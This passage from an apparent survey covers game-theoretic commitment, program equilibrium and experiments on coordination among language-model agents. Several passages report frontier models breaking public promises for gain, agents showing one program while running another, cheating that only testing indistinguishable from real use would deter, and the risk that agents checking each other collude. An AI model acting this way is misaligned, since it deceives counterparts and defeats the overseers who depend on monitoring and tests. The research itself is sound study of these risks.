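Later papers by Barelli, by Hellman, and by Bach and Tsakas reach the same conclusions from somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge, according to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023). It is less clear where a common prior would come from. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (2022), Ismail tries to derive one from the assumption that players know each other to be rational and to have correct beliefs. He proves that these two kinds of knowledge can contradict each other, but not in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

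### A commitment seen through noise

An agent that moves first can sometimes gain by committing itself in full view of the other. Suppose the seller's agent can reserve a van for 1 before the buyer's agent places its order. A small order earns each side 2. A large order earns the seller 4, and it earns the buyer 4 if there is a van but nothing if there isn't:

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
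| Van reserved | Seller 3, buyer 4 | Seller 1, buyer 2 |
| No van | Seller 4, buyer 0 | Seller 2, buyer 2 |

If the buyer's agent cannot see whether there is a van, the seller's agent saves money by not reserving one, whatever the size of the order. The buyer's agent foresees this and places a small order, so each side gets 2. If the buyer's agent can see whether there is a van, the seller's agent reserves one and receives a large order, which leaves both sides better off.

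Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees removes this advantage. Suppose the marketplace displays whether there is a van, and the display is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the seller's agent always reserved the van in equilibrium, the buyer's agent would know that any "no van" display was an error, so it would place a large order whatever it saw. But then the seller's agent could save 1 by not reserving the van, so this can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is the one with no van and a small order. The same argument works for any error rate above zero.

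van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. The van example has one too:

- The seller's agent reserves the van 99 percent of the time.
- The buyer's agent always places a large order if the display shows a van, and does so about 49 percent of the time if it does not.

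If the display shows no van, it is equally likely to be right or wrong, because the seller's agent fails to reserve the van exactly as often as the display is wrong. The buyer's agent then expects 2 from either order, so it is willing to randomise. The 49 percent probability it uses makes the seller's agent indifferent between reserving the van and not reserving it. The seller expects about 2.99 and the buyer 3.96, almost as much as with perfect observation. The buyer's agent has a reason to pay attention to the display because the seller's agent occasionally doesn't reserve the van.

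But the equilibrium with no van still exists, so the agents also need to expect the same equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the positive result to more players. For almost all payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise remains approximately achievable when the noise is small. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied the quality of the second player's signal across four versions of a game like Bagwell's. Experienced players' behaviour did not support his prediction.

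A small cost of observing a commitment can undermine it, just as noise can. If the buyer's agent had to pay a cent to see an accurate display, and was sure that the seller's agent always reserved the van, it would not look. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games such a cost leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the second player could not see the first player's move. But in the contest studied in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), where the second player can pay for a more or less precise signal, an equilibrium with randomisation preserves the full value of committing first.

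The marketplace could avoid the problem by imposing a fine of 2 on any seller's agent that fails to reserve a van. Reserving would then be the best choice for the seller's agent, whatever the buyer's agent ordered. The buyer's agent would need to know the rule and know that the seller's agent was rational, but it would not need to see the van.

### Programs that read each other

In the van example, only one agent commits itself. Suppose instead that two agents play Maor and Solan's Prisoner's Dilemma just once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, and the agents can't change this just by learning more about each other. A pair of conditional promises could change it, but each agent seems to need to know the other's decision before making its own.

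Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, solves this by having users submit programs to a shared computer, where each program can read the other's text. His program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both users submit it, both programs cooperate and each user gets 3. A user who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. Both users submitting this program is therefore an equilibrium, called a *program equilibrium*, even though the agents play only once.

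The program ends the regress because its condition concerns the other program's text, which it can compare with its own without predicting what either program will do. Whenever the texts are identical, both programs detect the match, so it is common knowledge between them.

The method works in other games too. Each user submits a program that contains a joint plan and a punishment for each player who might submit a different program. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support any payoffs that players can achieve by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

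But some pairs of conditional rules are inconsistent. If one agent will cooperate exactly when the other does, and the other will cooperate exactly when the first does not, no combination of actions obeys both rules. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* makes the general point that agents cannot both have fully observable decision rules and be free to choose any logically possible rule. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by restricting users to a simple programming language in which every program halts.

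Comparing texts is also fragile, because two programs with the same purpose will defect against each other if one user adds a space or renames a variable. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot and compare a population of slightly different CliqueBots to a war between cliques. A list of acceptable programs would help, but somebody would have to choose the programs in advance.

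### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues instead propose FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs and proofs. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit FairBot.

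It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. A result by the logician Martin Löb settles the matter. Write □φ for "φ has a proof in arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

If arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then arithmetic proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true":

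1. Given a proof of ψ, arithmetic can also prove that ψ has a proof. Together with what ψ says, this yields a proof of φ. Arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, arithmetic proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
3. This is equivalent to ψ, so arithmetic has now proved ψ and can prove □ψ.
4. From steps 2 and 3, arithmetic proves φ.

To apply the theorem, take two FairBots that may have different source code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues reason as follows, and arithmetic can prove each step:

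1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

Each FairBot can find this proof, so both cooperate. Neither has to wait for the other to decide, because the proof depends only on how the two programs work. Self-reference thus ends the regress of "I cooperate if you cooperate if I do". The statement "we both cooperate" follows from its own provability, much as a state of common knowledge includes everyone's knowledge of that state.

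The result depends on what the programs do if they find no proof. If two copies of the same program each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. This follows from a symmetry established in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps them in the outcome. The paper also proves that a program with this rule cooperates with a version of FairBot, which defects against it.

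A smaller weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program defects against one that always defects. For the second proof, it uses arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

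Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes a version by Critch that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have checked cooperation of this kind with the proof checker Lean. How high the limit must be is an open problem, so nobody can yet say how much computing time this form of cooperation would take.

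### Cooperation by simulation

It may be difficult or impossible to prove what an agent based on a large neural network will do. Another agent could instead run that agent's program and see what it does. But if both agents try this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends.

Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, a simulated program eventually cooperates without running another simulation. Each program that ran a simulation copies the result, so both real programs cooperate. With ε at 5 percent, each decision takes a chain of 20 programs on average.

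A program that always defects against this one averages 1.15, because it gets 4 in the 5 percent of cases when its opponent cooperates outright and 1 in the rest. It would get 3 by cooperating. The method resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. This program does not depend on how the other program's code is written, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that it also cooperates with the FairBot that searches for proofs.

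Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others 95 percent of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. A program could instead simulate one other player at random, but it might then punish the wrong one. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

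Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The programs use the list to determine how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. If there have been none, a program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the players in the earlier rounds, sees who defected first and responds. Since each simulation concerns an earlier round, the process must end. These programs can support nearly all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can support them all without the shared list.

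Early programs struggled to read code. In an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in 2013, the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs and asked whether each program would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time.

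### Is the code shown the code that runs?

These programs all work only if the code an agent shows is the code that will act for it. Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures this by running the programs users submit. If agents run their own programs, the seller's agent could show FairBot to the buyer's agent and then run a program that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that takes any action it likes but looks the same to the other player. They prove that if both players can do this, programs that do not randomise can support only the outcomes that are already equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. A program that would have cooperated before the other player's swap will still cooperate afterwards, because it cannot detect the swap, and the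 cheat will get 4.

Testing an agent does not fully solve the problem, because the seller's agent can still behave differently in a real sale after a thousand practice sales with the buyer's agent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such tests deter cheating only if an agent cannot tell a test from a real interaction. Language-model agents add a further difficulty because their behaviour depends on their instructions as well as their model, and a user may change the instructions after the inspection.

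But the check does not have to be perfect. If two users submit CliqueBot and each program's comparison of the texts is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the other's, each user gets about 2.98 on average. A user who submits any other program escapes detection only 1 percent of the time and gets at most 1.03 on average. The equilibrium survives the noise without randomising, unlike the seller's reservation of the van. In that case, the buyer's agent could stop paying attention to the display without the seller's agent noticing. But a user can remove CliqueBot's check only by changing the program's text, and the other program will probably detect the change.

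In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium when they could learn more about each other. They see this as a danger when developers use AI agents to check one another, because agents that can verify each other's intentions may collude more easily.

### The race to commit first

Even if agents can verify each other's programs, they may disagree about which agreement to make. Suppose the buyer's agent and the seller's agent can share a gain of 10. Each can stay flexible or commit itself to demanding 7:

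| | Seller's agent stays flexible | Seller's agent demands 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent stays flexible | Buyer 5, seller 5 | Buyer 3, seller 7 |
| Buyer's agent demands 7 | Buyer 7, seller 3 | No deal |

If the seller's agent learns that the buyer's agent has already committed to demanding 7, its best reply is to accept 3. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, and to make sure the other finds out in time. This is a *commitment race*. If both commit before hearing from each other, there is no deal.

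If the agents choose at the same moment, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 7 with probability 40 percent. An agent then expects 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 from demanding 7 and 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.2 from staying flexible. The deal fails 16 percent of the time, and each agent averages less than the 5 it would get from an even split.

In such a race, being able to observe the other agent's commitment can be a disadvantage. If the buyer's agent knows that the seller's agent reads every message before deciding, it can send its demand and count on the seller's agent to give in. But the buyer's agent gains nothing by sending its demand early if it knows that the seller's agent commits itself before reading any messages. The seller's agent may therefore prefer to be known for committing before it reads, even when reading would take no effort.

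Conditional programs do not remove the conflict. Tennenholtz's theorem allows an even split, but it also allows 7 for either side, because an agent can guarantee itself only 3. Suppose one user submits a program that accepts only an even split, the other submits one that accepts only 7 for its own side, and both programs punish any mismatch by demanding 7. The programs then reach no deal, although each would have worked with a copy of itself. This gives each user a reason to publish first.

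Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a way to reduce the damage without predicting who would win. As Levine explains, they ask whether users can change their agents' options and incentives so that no user does worse than if the agents had played the original game as well as they could. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* and give examples of games that allow one. The users would still have to agree on which change to make, and they may disagree if some favour one side.

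## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The theorems state what agents must know before they can rely on each other, but only experiments can show whether language-model agents acquire and use that knowledge. In the hidden-profile tasks, the agents collectively had the decisive facts but mostly failed to share them. A group can also fail when every member has the facts, either because no member knows what the others will do or because the members reason badly about the facts.

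### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents on a game with nothing at stake. The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of these numbers. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short reason, reads all the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. No messages are lost. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, and the group fails if the game is still going after 50 rounds.

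When all the agents were honest, fewer than half of the groups reached a valid agreement:

| Runs without saboteurs | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a prompt that says everyone is honest | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a prompt that warns of possible saboteurs | 59.1% |

Most of the failed groups ran out of time. Adding one to four real saboteurs to eight honest agents made success even rarer. These groups also failed mainly because they never finished, and they seldom stopped on a wrong result.

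After one round, these agents had all seen the same list of numbers, and if each had then chosen the smallest, the game would have ended. But nobody had given them that rule. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing, which is little help when all the proposals differ. An agent that chose the smallest number could not know that the others wouldn't choose the largest. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's terms, the agents' strategies were not common knowledge. However, the agents had 50 rounds in which to watch each other and adjust, so they probably also made poor use of what they saw.

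In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tried a classical remedy on a similar game. Fifteen honest agents, all copies of the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, played alongside varying numbers of saboteurs. Before an honest agent saw the latest proposals, a filter removed the largest and smallest, as many from each end as there were saboteurs. The filter raised agreement from 10 to 100 percent with two saboteurs, and from 30 to 100 percent with four. Removing six proposals from each end helped even without saboteurs, raising agreement from 60 to 100 percent.

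The filter only removes information, so the unfiltered agents cannot have failed because they lacked information. The filter left agents with proposals that were closer together, which made it easier to converge. Each figure comes from ten runs, and the saboteurs were easy to catch because they pushed towards the ends of the range. Anand and Pappas point out that a saboteur proposing moderate numbers could get past the filter. The filter also helped little in a network where some agents could not exchange messages directly, because groups there already did well without it.

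*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some groups of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters confidently agree on false claims.

### Five agents and five forks

The dining philosophers problem is a classic puzzle about computers that share resources. The agents have to avoid all making the same choice, unlike in the number game, where their choices have to match. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both forks beside it to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, none can eat.

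Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, had copies of one model play this game without exchanging messages. They counted a deadlock whenever the agents held all the forks and none of them had two, or when the agents had not eaten enough meals after 30 steps:

| Model | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
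| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, every model did worse than random moves, although GPT-5.2's result could be due to chance because each figure comes from only 20 to 30 games. Copies of a model that face the same situation tend to make the same move, which is the worst thing they can do here. When the agents took turns, each could see whether its neighbours had already taken a fork, so it no longer had to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still failed in many of these games because they kept waiting when they could have acted.

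The researchers then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents acting at once:

| What they added | Deadlocks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages before each move | 5.0% |
| An instruction to think about what the others will do | 5.0% |
| An instruction to vary the timing of moves at random | 0% |
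| A rule about which fork to pick up first | 0% |

One round of messages may achieve little because the agents all announce their plans at the same time. If all five announce that they will take the left fork, each learns that their plans clash but not how the others will respond. Further rounds let them react to each other's new plans until the plans differ. Even after three rounds, the agents did what they had announced only 76.2 percent of the time, so an announcement did not let the others know what the sender would do next.

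The rule about forks required even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents with the left. An agent can follow this rule without knowing what the others are doing. By contrast, letting the agents remember earlier moves made no detectable difference, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of information about the past.

Deadlocks also fell to 10 percent when ten agents played instead of five. Random moves never led to deadlock with ten agents, so this drop does not show that larger groups coordinate better.

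### Coordinating without messages

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating. When people are asked to pick the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100. These choices are called focal points because they stand out to everyone.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, a player had to pick any answer, guess a partner's answer, or coordinate with a partner. When free to pick any answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, they kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

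Compared with people, the models therefore matched each other best when the instructions did not mention a partner. They probably agreed because they had similar habits, not because they reasoned about each other. More reasoning did not help. After long deliberation, GPT-oss-120B often chose the first option, even though the order changed between runs. A prompt asking for the most culturally relevant answer did help, and brought the models level with people or ahead of them.

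Coordination should be easier between copies of the same model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models that knew they were playing with copies of themselves and could not communicate. They did better than the Nash equilibrium used as a baseline in most types of two-player game. However, the open-weight models did worse than the baseline when the players had to choose different actions, and most models did poorly in team games. Copies of a model can also give different answers to the same question. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gave models each scenario five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time in 92.7 percent of scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 61.4 percent.

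The game Cat & Dog tests whether agents notice that they lack a shared convention. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share a reward of 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free by leaving a light on or off, but they have not agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

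If Bob guesses, and the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends is q, signalling earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is at least 5 only if q is at least 0.75. With two equally natural conventions, q is about 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, identified that the players lacked a convention and that neither possible convention was better, but still chose "on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated a dog as the natural meaning of "on". Both had complete information about the game. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option.

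GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Giving all the models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers worked much better, and they then consistently took the guaranteed 5.

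Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

### Newer models and programs for strangers

The newest models do much better when they can write and test a program to play for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of a cooperative game and asked for a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models could test their programs only with copies of themselves. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs.

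One of the games is Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. One kitchen requires them to form a convention while they play. In that kitchen, programs trained by an older method scored 194 with a copy of themselves and −30 with a partner from a separate training run, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218, respectively. In a version of the card game Yokai, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 and 6.5 with independently written partners. Pairs of people scored 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games. The programs also worked with partners written by other companies' models.

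In the kitchen just described, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 when paired with a copy of themselves and 120 with an independently written partner. In Hanabi, the models' programs still did worse when paired with each other than the strongest earlier methods. But when the models received written conventions that human players use, their programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier general methods did.

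Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by older models coordinated badly even in simple games. Those models wrote each program in one go, without testing it, so the improvement may come from the newer models, the chance to revise, or both. Chirra and colleagues also mention that about 10,000 agents worked together on the recent Navier–Stokes breakthrough. The failures of Qwen3 in the number game and of Gemini 2.5 Flash at the table are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models can do, though none of these studies repeats those two games with the newest models.

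### Two halves of a maze

Agents that exchange messages freely can still fail because they understand the messages differently. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each had a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. For comparison, the researchers also gave both maps to a single agent.

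Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. An inability to combine the maps cannot explain the difference, because the single agent also had to combine them.

In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and then column, and the second as column and then row. Neither noticed the difference, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same either way. The second agent then reported a wall at (1,2), meaning column 1, row 2. The first agent read this as row 1, column 2, and accepted that there was a wall there even though its own map showed an open path. It then supported a move into the square where the wall actually was.

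Who spoke first also mattered. The scores here measure how much of the way to the goal the agents covered, with 1 for reaching it:

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two copies of o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, with o3 opening | 0.77 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, with GPT-4.1-mini opening | 0.62 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |

o3 usually opened by stating how it numbered rows and columns, listing what it could see and asking about specific hidden squares. GPT-4.1-mini tended to suggest a first move without defining its terms, and o3 then partly copied this style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that played the rest of the game alone, although o3 had seen only half the maze. For agents that trade, the equivalent is to settle what "delivered" or "in good condition" means before they negotiate a price.

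### Notes that another agent happens to read

Agents can even coordinate without knowing that they have a partner. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had four agents share a notebook that the instructions described to each agent as its own. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by a number called C_A. The second had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and multiply the sum by C_B. C_A was the second agent's sum and C_B was the first's, so the answer to both tasks was 34 × 39 = 1326.

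Two researchers built the experiment separately and ran it 50 times in each condition. For GPT-6 Astra, the results were:

| Condition | Runs in which both agents were right (first build, second build) |
|---|---|
| Shared notebook | 49, 47 |
| Private notebooks, with the same instructions | 0, 0 |
| Shared notebook, without the instruction to check it again before answering | 1, 0 |

All the agents looked in the notebook at the start, when it was empty. When told to check again, nearly all of them later found their partner's number. Without that instruction, none looked again after their partner had written, and in about half of the runs neither partner wrote anything down.

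Other models failed at a different step. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely wrote down its result, so its partner couldn't find it, and the two almost never succeeded. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the notebook beforehand, the agents succeeded in 48 and 50 of the 50 runs, which shows that they could use the information once they had it.

### Success without common knowledge

The answer to the notebook task, 1326, was at first distributed knowledge between the two partners. By the end both knew it, so everyone-knows held. But reading leaves no trace in the notebook, so neither agent could tell whether the other had read its number. Neither therefore knew that the other knew the answer, even if we credit an agent with knowing everything that follows from its local state. Without this second level of knowledge, the answer was not common knowledge.

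The agents seem to have treated C_A as something to look up, rarely thinking about each other. GPT-6 Astra agents wrote down their results about equally often whether the notebook was shared or private. With both kinds of notebook, at least one partner wrote something in every run when told to check the notebook again, and in roughly half of the runs without that instruction. In the main experiment, Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had a partner and had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another party, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. However, a model's recorded reasoning may leave out things that influenced its behavior.

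They succeeded because the task did not require common knowledge. An agent that had both numbers could give the right answer whatever its partner did. In the number game, every agent could see the list of proposals, and when the agents also knew that everyone was honest and every message arrived, the list was common knowledge. Many groups still failed to agree. A group's success or failure therefore does not show whether its members represent a fact as common knowledge. Agents may coordinate because they have similar habits, as in the focal-point questions, or because a designer has given them a good rule, as with the forks.

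A better test would change only what the agents can know about each other and see whether their behaviour changes, as the experiments with bakers and butchers did for people. Song, Hu, Li and Lee propose a test for language-model agents in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a paper in the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), *ToM4AI 2026*. Several agents would have to work out the colour of a key and unlock a door simultaneously. The proposal counts the agents as having approximate common knowledge if

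- they agree about the key and about what the others believe;
- they tell each other things like "I know that you know";
- none of them changes its mind for at least three turns.

Song and colleagues have designed an experiment in which some groups of agents would talk freely, some would have to state their own beliefs, and some would also have to state what the other agents believe. They expect the last groups to do best but have not reported any runs. A model that writes "I know that you know" may only be following the prompt that asks for such statements. All the agents would read the same transcript, so the design does not compare public messages with private ones. Sending some groups the same facts privately would show whether the agents respond to the difference.

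### Contracts, mediators and reputations

In most of these games, the agents had the same goal. When their goals differ, promises may not be reliable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports that frontier models easily break public promises when doing so is in their interest.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways to support cooperation in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in every combination, and told each to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 means the result when everyone defects, and 1 the result when everyone cooperates:

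| What the researchers added | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| Repetition: the same players may meet again and can see recent moves | 0.59 |
| Reputation: players meet new partners and see their recent moves | 0.32 |
| Extended reputation: players also see how their partners' earlier partners behaved | 0.23 |
| Mediation: players may let a mediator with a public plan choose for them | 0.70 |
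| Contracts: players may agree on binding payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these can support cooperation in equilibrium, as long as those that involve repetition have enough of it. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the agents need some reason to expect each other to cooperate.

Contracts and mediation can reduce what an agent has to know about the others. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Now add a contract under which any player who defects pays the other 2:

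| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| I defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. A player that knows the contract is binding doesn't need to know the other's plans. A mediator can have a similar effect. If it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player when only that player delegates, then delegating is never worse than defecting.

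When a game repeats or players have reputations, an agent has a reason to cooperate now only if it expects others to reward cooperation later. Models with access to reputations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58 percent of their explanations, far more often than models in the other conditions. They had enough records, since showing them more of the past lowered their scores, but they lacked a shared way to interpret those records. A player could see that its partner had defected but could not tell how others would judge it for punishing that partner.

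Some agents also failed to use what they knew. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but then chose at random, to stay unpredictable.

The researchers also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. Average scores rose to 0.99 or higher with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with nothing to support cooperation. The simulation changed how common each of the six models was but did not train any of them to exploit the rules.

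In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did well because their effects are easy to understand, but cautions against ranking whole families of mechanisms on these results. The study tested only one or two versions of each. For contracts and mediation, the players proposed and voted on terms before the game. The reputation versions had no such stage, so the players had no chance to agree on how to treat defectors.
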